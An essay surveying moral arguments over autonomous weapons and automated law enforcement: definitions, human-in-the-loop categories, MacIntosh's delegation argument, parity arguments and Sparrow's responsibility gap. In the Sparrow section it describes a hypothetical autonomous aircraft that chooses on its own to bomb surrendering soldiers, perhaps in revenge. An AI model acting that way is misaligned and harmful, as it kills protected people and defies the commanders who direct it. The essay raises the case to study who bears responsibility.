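# Autonomous weapons and automated law enforcement: the moral arguments

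## What autonomous weapons are and what a distinct moral problem would be

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned simple ones for decades, and software that recognises targets has widened what they can attack and where. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether handing lethal force to a machine is wrong in a way that firing a shell or ordering a soldier to shoot is not. States have discussed these weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons since 2014. In a related dispute about law enforcement, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that engineers can design machines without human biases, and that the rule of law therefore requires automating enforcement.

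### How the weapons work

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) argues that autonomous weapons change how people designate a target. For centuries soldiers aimed at a particular thing, but people specify an autonomous weapon's target beforehand, with an abstract rule. Instead of ordering a gunner to fire at a particular tank on a ridge, for example,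 an officer might release a weapon to destroy any tank of that type in the valley.

This definition excludes much of what newspapers call autonomous. The ICRC leaves out weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, along with software that only advises a commander. Its definition does include crude devices with no artificial intelligence, so it covers some systems usually called automatic rather than autonomous. An automatic system gives a fixed response to a simple signal, as a mine explodes when something presses on it. Autonomy in the more demanding sense, as Ganascia and colleagues define it, means functioning independently and behaving in non-trivial ways in complex, changing and unpredictable surroundings. The difference is one of degree. Most of the philosophical worry is about the more complex systems, because a weapon may work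 exactly as its designers intended and still leave them unsure which objects it will attack and why. Neither sense of "autonomous" implies free will or a conscience.

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to mines, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The disagreement matters morally because anyone who counts mines as autonomous weapons has to accept that machines have been selecting human targets for a long time.

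Officials also classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only veto an attack that the weapon will otherwise carry out. When the human is out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, but the match is only approximate. For example, the Pentagon's definition allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, so one approval can cover several strikes. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives an awkward case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty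 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers hunting each one separately.

The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is no clearer. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. Its commander can switch it off, which looks like supervision, but the gun finds and attacks targets without help, faster than anyone could follow. A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore still autonomous, because it selects its own targets even if a human can veto the attack. The Pentagon's definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that an operator can override.

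### From land mines to learning systems

The land mine is at the simple end of the range. It reacts to pressure, whether from a soldier's foot or a farmer's. Ship-defence guns are more selective. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that an operator normally identifies incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them. If too many arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode, in which the computer selects and shoots at the threats, and can switch it off again. More than two dozen militaries have used such guns for decades without opposition.

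A loitering munition is a missile or drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects emissions from enemy radars and dives on the radars. Horowitz points out that it will destroy a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base, though he does not consider such a simple rule inherently unpredictable. The most extreme case is a weapon that learns, so that its functioning could keep changing after activation. The ICRC holds that a user could not understand or predict what such a weapon would do, and that this alone might make it unlawful.

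Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used, not only on its hardware. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and complete a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the drone were allowed to make that decision, the same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon. The status of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, is less certain. A United Nations report of 2021 discussed it in connection with the civil war in Libya, where it was reportedly used against retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts therefore called it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

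In late 2026 most autonomous weapons in service still have narrow uses. According to the ICRC, they attack missiles, radars or warships, generally where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The war in Ukraine is putting pressure on those limits. Russia fielded the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator, even under radio jamming. Both sides now use large numbers of drones and increasingly fly them with artificial intelligence, as Fuchs (2026) reports in *KI am Schlachtfeld*. But according to *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the software helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming but cannot yet replace the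 operator completely. Drones that only home in on a target chosen by their pilot fall outside the definition, so counts of "AI drones" are a poor measure of how many autonomous weapons are in use. American policy permits autonomous weapons. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous one, and of no official statement that it had not. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite American drone operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

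### The rules of war and liability to be killed

Three rules of war recur in arguments about these weapons. Distinction protects civilians by requiring armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets, so a pilot may bomb a barracks but not the school across the road. Necessity limits force to what a military aim needs, so an army that has surrounded a garrison and knows it is about to surrender has no justification for shelling it first. Proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military aim. In Horowitz's example of the radar on the school roof, the radar is a military target, but the children underneath may make the attack unlawful, depending on how much destroying the radar would achieve.

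Applying these rules takes interpretation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a child crouched by a roadside who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to infer what people intend. The ICRC draws a legal conclusion from the same difficulty. It reads the rules as requiring humans to judge whether an attack is lawful in its context, and as forbidding them to delegate that judgement to a machine. On this reading, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon must assess beforehand every strike it could make, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active. This legal position leaves open whether morality requires the same.

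Moral philosophers add the idea of liability. People are liable to be killed when they have lost the right not to be killed through their own conduct or role. A gunner shelling a town is liable until he surrenders, but a baker in the town is not. Some philosophers hold that all combatants are liable because of their role alone, while others hold that those who fight justly keep their right not to be killed.

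This idea lets us consider the question about machines by itself. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills an enemy soldier who is liable to be killed, no civilians are harmed, and the attack breaks none of the three rules. If something is still wrong with the attack, it must be how the killing came about, rather than who died or how many.

### The test for a distinct problem

Here, a "special moral problem" means a moral reason against using an autonomous weapon that arises because a machine selects and attacks the target, and that does not apply equally to using other weapons or human subordinates. The no-special-problem thesis is the view that no such reason exists in principle. Someone can accept this thesis and still want to ban many autonomous weapons, much as states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines because of their indiscriminate effects, without relying on a theory of machine choice.

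An in-principle objection to autonomous weapons would still hold if the machine worked perfectly, meaning that it never misidentified a target and attacked only what its users could lawfully and rightly attack. One example is the claim that no one should die by the decision of something that cannot understand what death is. A contingent objection depends on how well the machine works or how people use it. For example, a drone may mistake a broom for a rifle, or a government may turn its drones on its own citizens.

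An objection to autonomous weapons is contingent if it concerns something the machine does badly and would lapse if a machine did it well. Such an objection can still be strong. A weapon that cannot tell farmers from fighters should not be used, whatever philosophers conclude about perfect machines. The defect may also be permanent. Ramos holds that more data and computing power will not cure the failings of machines in close combat, because the task calls for judgement and machines only compute. Even if he is right, his objection is contingent, because it would not apply to a machine that did the task well. Critics who want an in-principle objection need to say what such a machine would still lack. They might argue, for instance, that it would reach the right answer without acting for the right reasons.

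How much an objection weighs is separate from whether it would still apply if the weapon performed perfectly. A pro tanto reason always counts but can be outweighed, as a promise to meet a friend can be outweighed by the need to help at an accident. An absolute prohibition cannot be outweighed. Showing that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle therefore does not, without further argument, show that they are never permissible. For example, a warship with a gun that can fire automatically may face more incoming missiles than its crew can shoot down by hand. If there is a pro tanto reason against letting a machine choose targets, it applies to this gun too, assuming that the missiles carry no people but the gun might hit a piloted aircraft. Saving the crew's lives could still outweigh that reason. The captain would have to leave the automatic mode off only if the prohibition were absolute.

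Given these distinctions, an objection shows a distinct moral problem only if it holds for a perfectly working machine and does not apply equally to artillery, mines or a human subordinate. The complaint that autonomous weapons misidentify civilians fails the first condition, since a perfect machine would not. The complaint that a commander does not know whom the weapon will kill meets it, because the ICRC is right that this ignorance results from how the weapon functions. But it fails the second condition, because a commander who lays a minefield or sends out a patrol with orders to engage any enemy it meets does not know this either. Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the killings is more promising.

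Much depends on the word "equally". Horowitz imagines cruise missiles that loiter for days and travel around the world searching for targets that meet certain criteria. Their users would know far less about the people they will kill than a gunner knows about the people near where a shell will land. A difference in degree can matter morally, but it points to a distinct moral problem only if the extra uncertainty arises because the machine selects the target. If it arises from the length of the flight, a human crew with the same orders and fuel would raise the same problem.

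A critic may reasonably say that autonomous weapons are troubling because they select targets without being people. They differ in this from artillery shells, which do not select anyone, and from subordinate soldiers, who can understand an order, refuse it and answer for what follows. Mines are the hard case for this objection. If a pressure plate selects whoever steps on it, the objection applies equally to mines and is not specific to newer weapons. To avoid that result, the critic has to explain what a more sophisticated machine does when it picks out a human being that a pressure plate does not do.

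## The argument that deploying a machine is ordinary delegation

People often hand dangerous or important tasks to others. A commander sends out a patrol, a police chief puts an officer on the street, and a client sends a lawyer into court, but none of them can control everything the others do. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, calls this deputation, which means giving a task to an agent without directly controlling how the agent then acts. The moral and legal rules for deputation are old and well developed. MacIntosh concludes that using a robot as the deputy raises few new philosophical issues.

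### MacIntosh's argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Societies divide moral and legal work among roles. Legislators make laws, police decide whom to arrest, judges decide guilt and penalty, and a private's responsibilities differ from a corporal's.
2. Each agent therefore needs only the competence that its own role requires. An investigator who gathers evidence need not know how to select a jury. A machine, likewise, need only pass a test the size of its role.
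3. We already accept fallible people in these roles. We do not abolish the courts because they sometimes make mistakes, and we do not necessarily dismiss an officer who makes one.
4. People in lower roles already carry out decisions from above almost automatically. Police can complain that a law is not working, but they cannot change it.
5. So a machine may take over a role if it does the job at least as well as fallible humans do, and if the whole system still works as well as before. Sending such a machine differs little from sending a soldier, a police officer or a lawyer.

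The role-sized test adapts Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a person chatting with it cannot tell it from a human. In MacIntosh's moral version, the machine's conduct has to match that of a morally competent agent. He says that no individual has to pass a "God level" version covering every situation anyone could face, though the system as a whole might have to. A machine guarding an ammunition depot, for example, would have to tell intruders from staff and give a warning before firing. It would not have to know whether the war was just, and armies do not require this of human sentries either.

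This is a good answer to critics who would not let a robot use force until it had mastered all of morality, but it leaves open which duties a given role includes. Armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders and to explain their actions at an inquiry. If those duties are part of the soldier's role, a machine has to perform them to pass the test. MacIntosh could reply that other people might take them over, since only the whole system has to pass. For instance, a legal officer might approve each release of the weapon, and an engineer might answer for its errors. But the army would then have had to reorganise itself around the machine, and sending it would no longer be much like sending a soldier.

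The claim that lower ranks act almost automatically is the weakest step. Suppose a private at a checkpoint has orders to fire on any car that tries to ram the barrier. She does not reconsider the order, but she still has to decide whether the car speeding towards her is attacking or has lost its brakes. She can follow a policy from above and still use a great deal of judgement. MacIntosh has better examples elsewhere in the article, such as officials who admit refugees by scoring a checklist, whom he describes as "very slow cogs" in a procedure that others designed. Unlike the private's orders, that procedure already excludes the official's judgement, so a computer could replace the official with little moral loss.

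### The exception for current technology

MacIntosh claims that robot deputies raise no new problem, except for what "the limits of robot technology at a given time" mean for responsible deputation. A commander who sends a machine that is unfit for the job acts irresponsibly, as a police chief would by arming an untrained recruit. In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) adds that commanders are still to blame if they delegate to someone they know is likely to commit an atrocity, or to a machine whose design makes it highly unpredictable. But he allows a risky delegation when the chance of disaster is very small relative to the good the commander expects.

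Under this exception, whether a weapon is permissible depends on whether it is competent for its task in the place where it will operate. Someone could therefore accept all five steps and still oppose every autonomous weapon now on sale.

MacIntosh thought perception was the hardest ability to automate. A program can easily find a mistake in a tax return once someone has typed in the figures, but in 2016 a computer had great difficulty recognising a signature on a cheque or signs of pain in a patient. Some of these examples have aged, and drones in Ukraine now use software to recognise targets. MacIntosh concluded from this difficulty that it would arguably be easier to build an autonomous general than an autonomous soldier. He imagined a program called "WebGeneral" that would collect information from platoon leaders about the risk to soldiers and civilians and the importance of the target,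 then authorise or refuse the mission. On this account, the lowest ranks, who supposedly act most like robots, have the jobs that are hardest to automate. The argument therefore favours automating an army's headquarters before its rifle squads, whereas an autonomous weapon does part of a rifle squad's work.

At the end of the article, MacIntosh goes further and argues that we should let a device choose behaviour that could affect people's welfare only if it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where we expect it to work. For the device to answer for its conduct in place of its makers and users, he requires that it be able to set its own goals. A device that met both conditions would have to be a full moral agent, able to justify its choices, respond to objections and learn from its moral mistakes. He writes that such an agent "must care". Israel's Harpy,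 a weapon that dives on enemy radars, has none of these abilities.

MacIntosh may intend these conditions only for machines with far more freedom than the Harpy has. Applying them to every weapon that selects its own targets would rule out practically all the autonomous weapons in service. But if he exempts weapons like the Harpy, he permits machines that are not moral agents, and sending one is much less obviously like sending a soldier, who is a moral agent.

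### The parity argument

Other defenders of the no-special-problem thesis argue from parity, pointing out that an objection to autonomous weapons also condemns some weapon or practice that nearly everyone accepts. Critics must then give up either the practice or the objection. For example, one objection is that an army able to kill with impunity has fewer reasons not to kill. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that remotely controlled drones already create this imbalance. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

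The philosopher Stephen Kershnar defended the thesis in a 2013 chapter by appealing to rights. According to van der Linden's review of the book, *Killing by Remote Control* (2015), Kershnar holds that autonomous weapons pose no special problem because they do not necessarily violate the rights of attackers, defenders or third parties. Suppose a machine destroys an artillery battery that is shelling a town and kills only the gunners, who are liable to be killed. This violates no one's rights, so it is not wrong if killing in war is wrong only when it violates someone's rights.

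The argument assumes that nobody has a right against being killed by a machine in particular, which some critics dispute, and that rights capture everything that can be wrong with a killing. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) argues that these weapons are bad because they replace human agency in war with artificial agency, and that this points to a wider problem about the role of rights in just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how states may fight. If this is correct, a killing could be objectionable without violating anyone's rights, for a reason that Kershnar's argument does not address.

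Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, defends a narrower claim, that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. She examines four arguments against this claim and finds none convincing. One is that nobody can program moral judgement because it cannot be reduced to rules. Her reply, quoted in Arandjelović's *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, is that the machine need not be a sophisticated moral reasoner, provided that a conscientious officer deploys it only where it can identify "sufficient conditions" for permissible killing.

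A weapon sent against tanks in an empty desert can attack one type of tank and ignore everything else, including many enemies it could permissibly have attacked. It does not have to resolve hard cases, because the officer has made the moral judgements beforehand. But conditions can change after the officer releases the weapon. A tank's crew may climb out to surrender, or refugees may shelter beside it. The officer has to foresee such changes, or limit the weapon's area and time of operation enough to make them unlikely. Burri's reply therefore supports limited uses and leaves open whether others are permissible. Arandjelović thinks the reply works but is needlessly cautious. He makes his own parity argument, that critics demand more of machines than of people, whose moral judgements are also inconsistent.

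*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) responds to five objections, mostly by comparing the weapons with self-driving cars. Hackers could take over either. Critics doubt that a weapon can tell fighters from civilians, but Dombrovszki considers this no harder than driving in a city, where a car has to respond to a police officer's hand signals and to pedestrians who appear where they should not. A self-driving car can also kill someone when nobody is clearly to blame, and he complains that scholars treat this as a problem to solve for cars but as a reason to ban weapons. He answers the objection that autonomous weapons would tempt the stronger side into war by noting that gunpowder and nuclear weapons also gave one side a large temporary advantage. He concludes that we should either welcome autonomous weapons along with other potentially lethal AI or reject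 all of it.

Dombrovszki quotes Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who find it plausible that no autonomous system could be good enough to make life-and-death decisions. They also point out that driverless cars are built for peaceful purposes and rarely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki answers that enemy combatants are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison. This answer assumes it is acceptable for a machine to kill combatants, which is the point in dispute.

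The comparison with cars has a more basic limitation. An objection that applies to both cars and autonomous weapons may apply to any machine that makes lethal choices. It would still distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery and soldiers. Dombrovszki may well have shown that philosophers are inconsistent about AI, but autonomous weapons could raise a problem that other weapons and human subordinates do not.

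### An artillery battery

A comparison with artillery avoids that limitation. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, draws on experience in a field artillery unit. An officer sees an enemy position, perhaps because intelligence analysts have said where to look, and has an observer request fire on it. A fire direction centre checks that the shells will not hit civilians or friendly troops. If it approves the request, it passes the firing angle to the guns, and the crews fire. Commanders have set the permissions and procedures beforehand. According to Bogosian, nobody in this process considers whether the killing is moral. If innocent people are mistakenly killed, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad. So if killing by machine is wrong because no individual deliberates or takes responsibility, killing by artillery is wrong for the same reason.

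Bogosian is right that critics often compare machines with an imaginary soldier who deliberates about each killing. Infantry frequently fire at a position rather than a person, and they memorise rules of engagement governing when they may shoot. The gun crew in the example never deliberates about the target and may never see it.

But an autonomous weapon takes over the work of the officer and the observer, not that of the gun crew. The officer and the observer look at a particular place and judge that enemy soldiers are there. If an army installed machinery to load and aim the guns, very little would change morally, and the result would not be an autonomous weapon, since the officer would still have chosen the target. The staff who check for civilians also exercise judgement. The army has divided the judgement among several people without getting rid of it, and even the crew keeps some. Bogosian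 says that soldiers follow orders as long as the orders are lawful, so a crew that learned its target was a hospital could refuse to fire.

The comparison is closer when nobody watches the target. Suppose a battery shells a crossroads at night because enemy supply trucks often use it, without anyone picking out a particular truck or driver. An autonomous weapon waiting above the same crossroads might do better, since it could hold its fire if only a bus came past. Anyone who accepts the shelling cannot object to the weapon merely because no human judged the individual victim. The remaining difference is that the weapon itself selects the target.

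One reader of Bogosian's post raised a different objection, which also bears on MacIntosh's point about fallibility. Automated systems, the reader argued, might make fewer small mistakes than humans but more enormous ones, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms helped send American share prices down by about a tenth within minutes. Bogosian replied that soldiers also behave unexpectedly, and that armies are unlikely to want machines that make serious errors much more often than people do. This does not fully answer the objection, because a fault in shared software can affect every copy of a weapon, whereas soldiers rarely all make the same mistake at once. A machine with a lower average error rate could therefore be a worse deputy. The objection is contingent, since better engineering could in principle remove the fault.

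### Between a soldier and a gun

A soldier who enters a house and finds children there can understand that his officer did not know about them, and hold his fire. If the officer orders him to shoot anyway, he can refuse. If he shoots, a court can punish him. These safeguards are part of what makes it reasonable to let soldiers act out of their commander's sight. A machine might produce the same results as a good soldier without any of these safeguards.

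Kershnar regards autonomous weapons as complex tools with no more moral agency than simple ones, according to *Drones in the Crosshairs*, a 2013 review in The Philosophers' Magazine. The review objects that a passive tool acts only through its user, while these machines recommend a course of action to their operator. A fully autonomous weapon also carries out that action. With a gun, the user picks the target and can answer for the choice.

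A machine that chooses but cannot answer for its choice therefore lacks both the accountability that makes soldiers acceptable deputies and the direct human control that makes guns acceptable tools. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on the critics' case, reconstructs their argument that, because commanders do not directly control the weapons, using them is legitimate only if the weapons themselves have moral agency or accountability.

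Parity arguments can obscure this problem by comparing the machine to something different for each objection. If a critic objects that nobody can punish a machine, the defender replies that nobody can punish a rifle either. If the critic objects that the commander does not know whom the machine will kill, the defender replies that a commander who sends out a patrol does not know whom it will kill either. Both replies are true, but the rifle's user knows what he is aiming at, and the members of the patrol can be held responsible for what they do. To meet the objection, a defender needs a single accepted practice in which something that cannot be held responsible chooses the victim.

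Police dogs may already occupy the middle ground between a person and a tool. A handler who sends a dog into a dark warehouse after a burglar does not know exactly whom it will bite. We hold the handler responsible, not the dog, and restrict when he may release it. This suggests that occupying the middle ground is not wrong in itself. The arrangement seems tolerable because dog bites rarely kill, the handler is usually close enough to call the dog off, and he would not release it in a crowded market. A weapon that kills people many miles away, hours after its release, offers few of these assurances.

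A machine also cannot claim self-defence, one of the soldier's usual justifications. MacIntosh (2014), in the draft paper *Firing, Forgetting*, concedes this for a robot without interests of its own. A frightened soldier who shoots a man running towards him may have that justification, but the machine that replaces him does not. MacIntosh replies that violence can have other justifications, such as defending other people, and that an army may protect expensive equipment it needs for good ends. The reply is fair, but it means that a commander cannot simply transfer the soldier's permission to shoot to the machine. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, notes that supporters count the same difference as an advantage, because a robot that need not protect itself can take more risks and gather more information before using deadly force.

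### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that the machine only applies criteria that people gave it, and so does not choose in any sense that matters. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, although critical of the weapons, agrees that they are best seen as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. The philosopher Michael Robillard argues that either the machine only executes human decisions, in which case humans are responsible, or it is a real agent and is responsible itself. The defenders' reply is convincing for the Harpy, which follows one simple rule, but less so for a weapon that has learned from examples to recognise "hostile behaviour", because its programmers may be unable to state the criteria it applies.

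A second reply is that delegation has never required the deputy to bear all the responsibility. MacIntosh points out in *Fire and Forget* that commanders routinely leave life-and-death decisions to subordinates who have their own detailed criteria, and that the commanders cannot say in advance who will die. Dombrovszki adds that the chain of command places responsibility, and the burden of punishment, on commanders instead of their soldiers. That is too strong, since courts also convict ordinary soldiers of war crimes, but commanders do answer for much that they did not personally do. *Meaningful human command* (2023) builds on this idea by treating human control over a weapon as a matter of command. It proposes "advance control directives", instructions that people set down beforehand, to make moral and legal responsibility possible. Schieman likewise argues in *The Soldier's Share* that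 our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully.

Burri gives the example of a programmer who hides the fact that a weapon's software is dangerously unpredictable. She says the programmer is responsible for any unforeseeable harm that follows, because he passed off a dangerous tool as relatively safe. Arandjelović objects that the example is not the hard case, since the programmer did foresee the danger. Burri also suggests that we might hold a sufficiently advanced machine itself accountable, because accountability involves more than making wrongdoers suffer. Arandjelović replies that the alternatives, such as apology and remorse, also require a being that can feel. He is right on both points, but neither affects Burri's main claim that a machine's decision is not automatically flawed.

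In the hard case, a careful commander sends a well-tested weapon to a suitable area, and it kills a farmer anyway. If a soldier on patrol had killed the farmer, we could ask whether the soldier had been reckless, even if his commander had done everything right. With the machine, we can ask only about its makers and users, and none of them was careless. Defenders can call the death an accident, as they would if a properly made shell had gone astray. They can also deny that permissibility depends on finding someone responsible. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) takes the second view and defends the use of such weapons. Critics who reject both answers have to show that a careful commander wrongs people by sending the machine, even though he would not have wronged them by sending an equally reliable soldier.

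## Responsibility for wrongful killings and the risk imposed on civilians

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the best-known argument that even a careful commander does wrong by sending an autonomous weapon. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine understood the situation and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or perhaps it was avenging robots the enemy had recently destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the pilot is a machine.

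### Sparrow's argument

His answer is that we could not fairly charge anyone, and that using such weapons is therefore unethical. In steps:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, civilian deaths above all.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous machine kills wrongfully, it is unfair to hold its designers or its commander responsible, and the machine itself cannot be responsible.
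3. There are no other plausible candidates.
4. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow defends the first step as a minimum of respect. He says that we treat an enemy like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The step also has a practical basis, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits. It allows for accidents, since it rules out a means of fighting only if that means typically leaves nobody responsible. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines already fail this test, because nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them.

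The argument depends mostly on its second step. Designers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming designers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

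Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he says existing autonomous weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. But he thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander when a machine really chooses its own targets, because her orders influence what it does without determining it.

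The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that an agent is morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would count as punishment only if its suffering could move us as a person's does, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, we would have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, and armies would lose their main reason for sending machines instead of people.

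Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not control, but he does not understand what he is doing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will also fall somewhere between a tool and a responsible person for the foreseeable future. We could still punish the commander to satisfy the victims' claim to justice, but this would be unjust to her.

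Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement because combat is getting faster and the enemy can jam radio links. A version of the problem would remain even if a human approved each attack. A fighter pilot may have seconds to act on a display in which software has marked another aircraft as hostile. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

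Whether this is an in-principle objection depends on how we read the first step. A perfectly working machine would not bomb surrendering soldiers, so if the worry is only about unpunished war crimes, the objection does not apply to it. But Sparrow also says that someone must take responsibility for killing legitimate enemy targets, and that demand applies even to a perfect machine. It is also harder to defend, because a commander who sends a reliable machine to destroy an enemy tank column seems plainly responsible for the deaths of the crews. We are troubled instead by the case in which the machine does something the commander did not want.

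### Where the term comes from

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines in general. Matthias starts with how blame for machines is usually divided. The manufacturer specifies in a manual what a device will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If the device departs from the specification, the manufacturer is to blame. This works because the manual gives the operator control, and Matthias holds that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control.

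Learning machines disrupt the usual way of assigning responsibility. Matthias gives the example of an office lift that adjusts itself to the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that nobody could have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn, so its mistakes are not necessarily the result of faulty workmanship. He thinks society will not give up such machines and will therefore have to face the resulting gap in responsibility.

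Sparrow and Matthias are often cited together, but they disagree about when a responsibility gap arises. Matthias thinks it arises whenever the people concerned cannot predict or control what the machine does. Sparrow says that a commander is still responsible for a machine that is merely unpredictable, as with artillery, and that the gap arises only when the machine really chooses. Matthias's version covers more machines, including some that armies could build now. It is also easier to answer, because someone who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine is responsible for doing so. Matthias concedes something like this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Alex Leveringhaus, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, surveys this argument along with two others and concludes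 that autonomous weapons are currently problematic because they are not predictable enough, an objection that would no longer apply if they became so.

### Robillard's dilemma

Sparrow's version needs a machine that makes its own decisions but is not responsible for them. Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that this combination is incoherent. In his view, either the machine only executes human decisions, or it is an agent in the morally relevant sense and is therefore responsible itself. Such an agent may also have rights, so switching it off or making it fight could wrong it. If the machine is not an agent, the people involved are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally the same as any other unforeseeable equipment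 failure.

The second half of the dilemma is convincing for most of today's weapons. If a Harpy dives on the wrong radar, we can ask who chose the search area and what they knew about it. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a blog post drawn from the article, Robillard adds that talk of a responsibility gap can itself do harm, because it gives programmers and officers a reason not to examine their own part in a death.

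But agency comes in degrees. *On the moral responsibility of military robots* (Hellström 2012) uses the term "autonomous power" for how much a device can do and decide by itself, which can increase gradually. Robillard himself writes in a post that an autonomous machine would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy. Suppose a machine understands enough to bear three tenths of the blame that a human pilot would bear for bombing the surrendering soldiers. Its designers and commander took every reasonable precaution, so they bear none. The machine alone is then to blame, and only partly, for a killing that would have made a human pilot fully blameworthy.

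Robillard could reply that there is no fixed amount of blame that we have to assign in full. When a confused teenager kills someone, we do not look for another person to take the rest of the blame. This seems right, but Robillard would then have conceded that there can be wrongful killings for which nobody is fully responsible, which is most of what Sparrow needs. These killings do not look much like accidents, because something selected the victims for reasons.

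Robillard could instead define "agent in the morally relevant sense" so strictly that only fully responsible beings count. The dilemma would then cover every case, but its second half would have to cover children, dogs and sophisticated machines as well as jammed rifles. It is not obvious that whatever a child, a dog or a sophisticated machine does unforeseeably is "just an accident", and Robillard would need an argument beyond the dilemma itself to show that it is.

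The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a machine with partial agency can itself be to blame, a possibility that Sparrow dismisses. The essay proposes giving military robots "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that an action was wrong and how seriously, and that makes the robot revise its judgements when people criticise it. Such a robot would feel no pain and would understand morality only within its military task. The essay also cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. About 65 per cent of them held it at least partly accountable, while none said this about a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the result shows that people will blame a machine that made no decision, and tells us little about when such blame is justified. A robot's correcting itself after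 criticism would also be a useful improvement to its software, but it is not what victims' families usually mean by justice.

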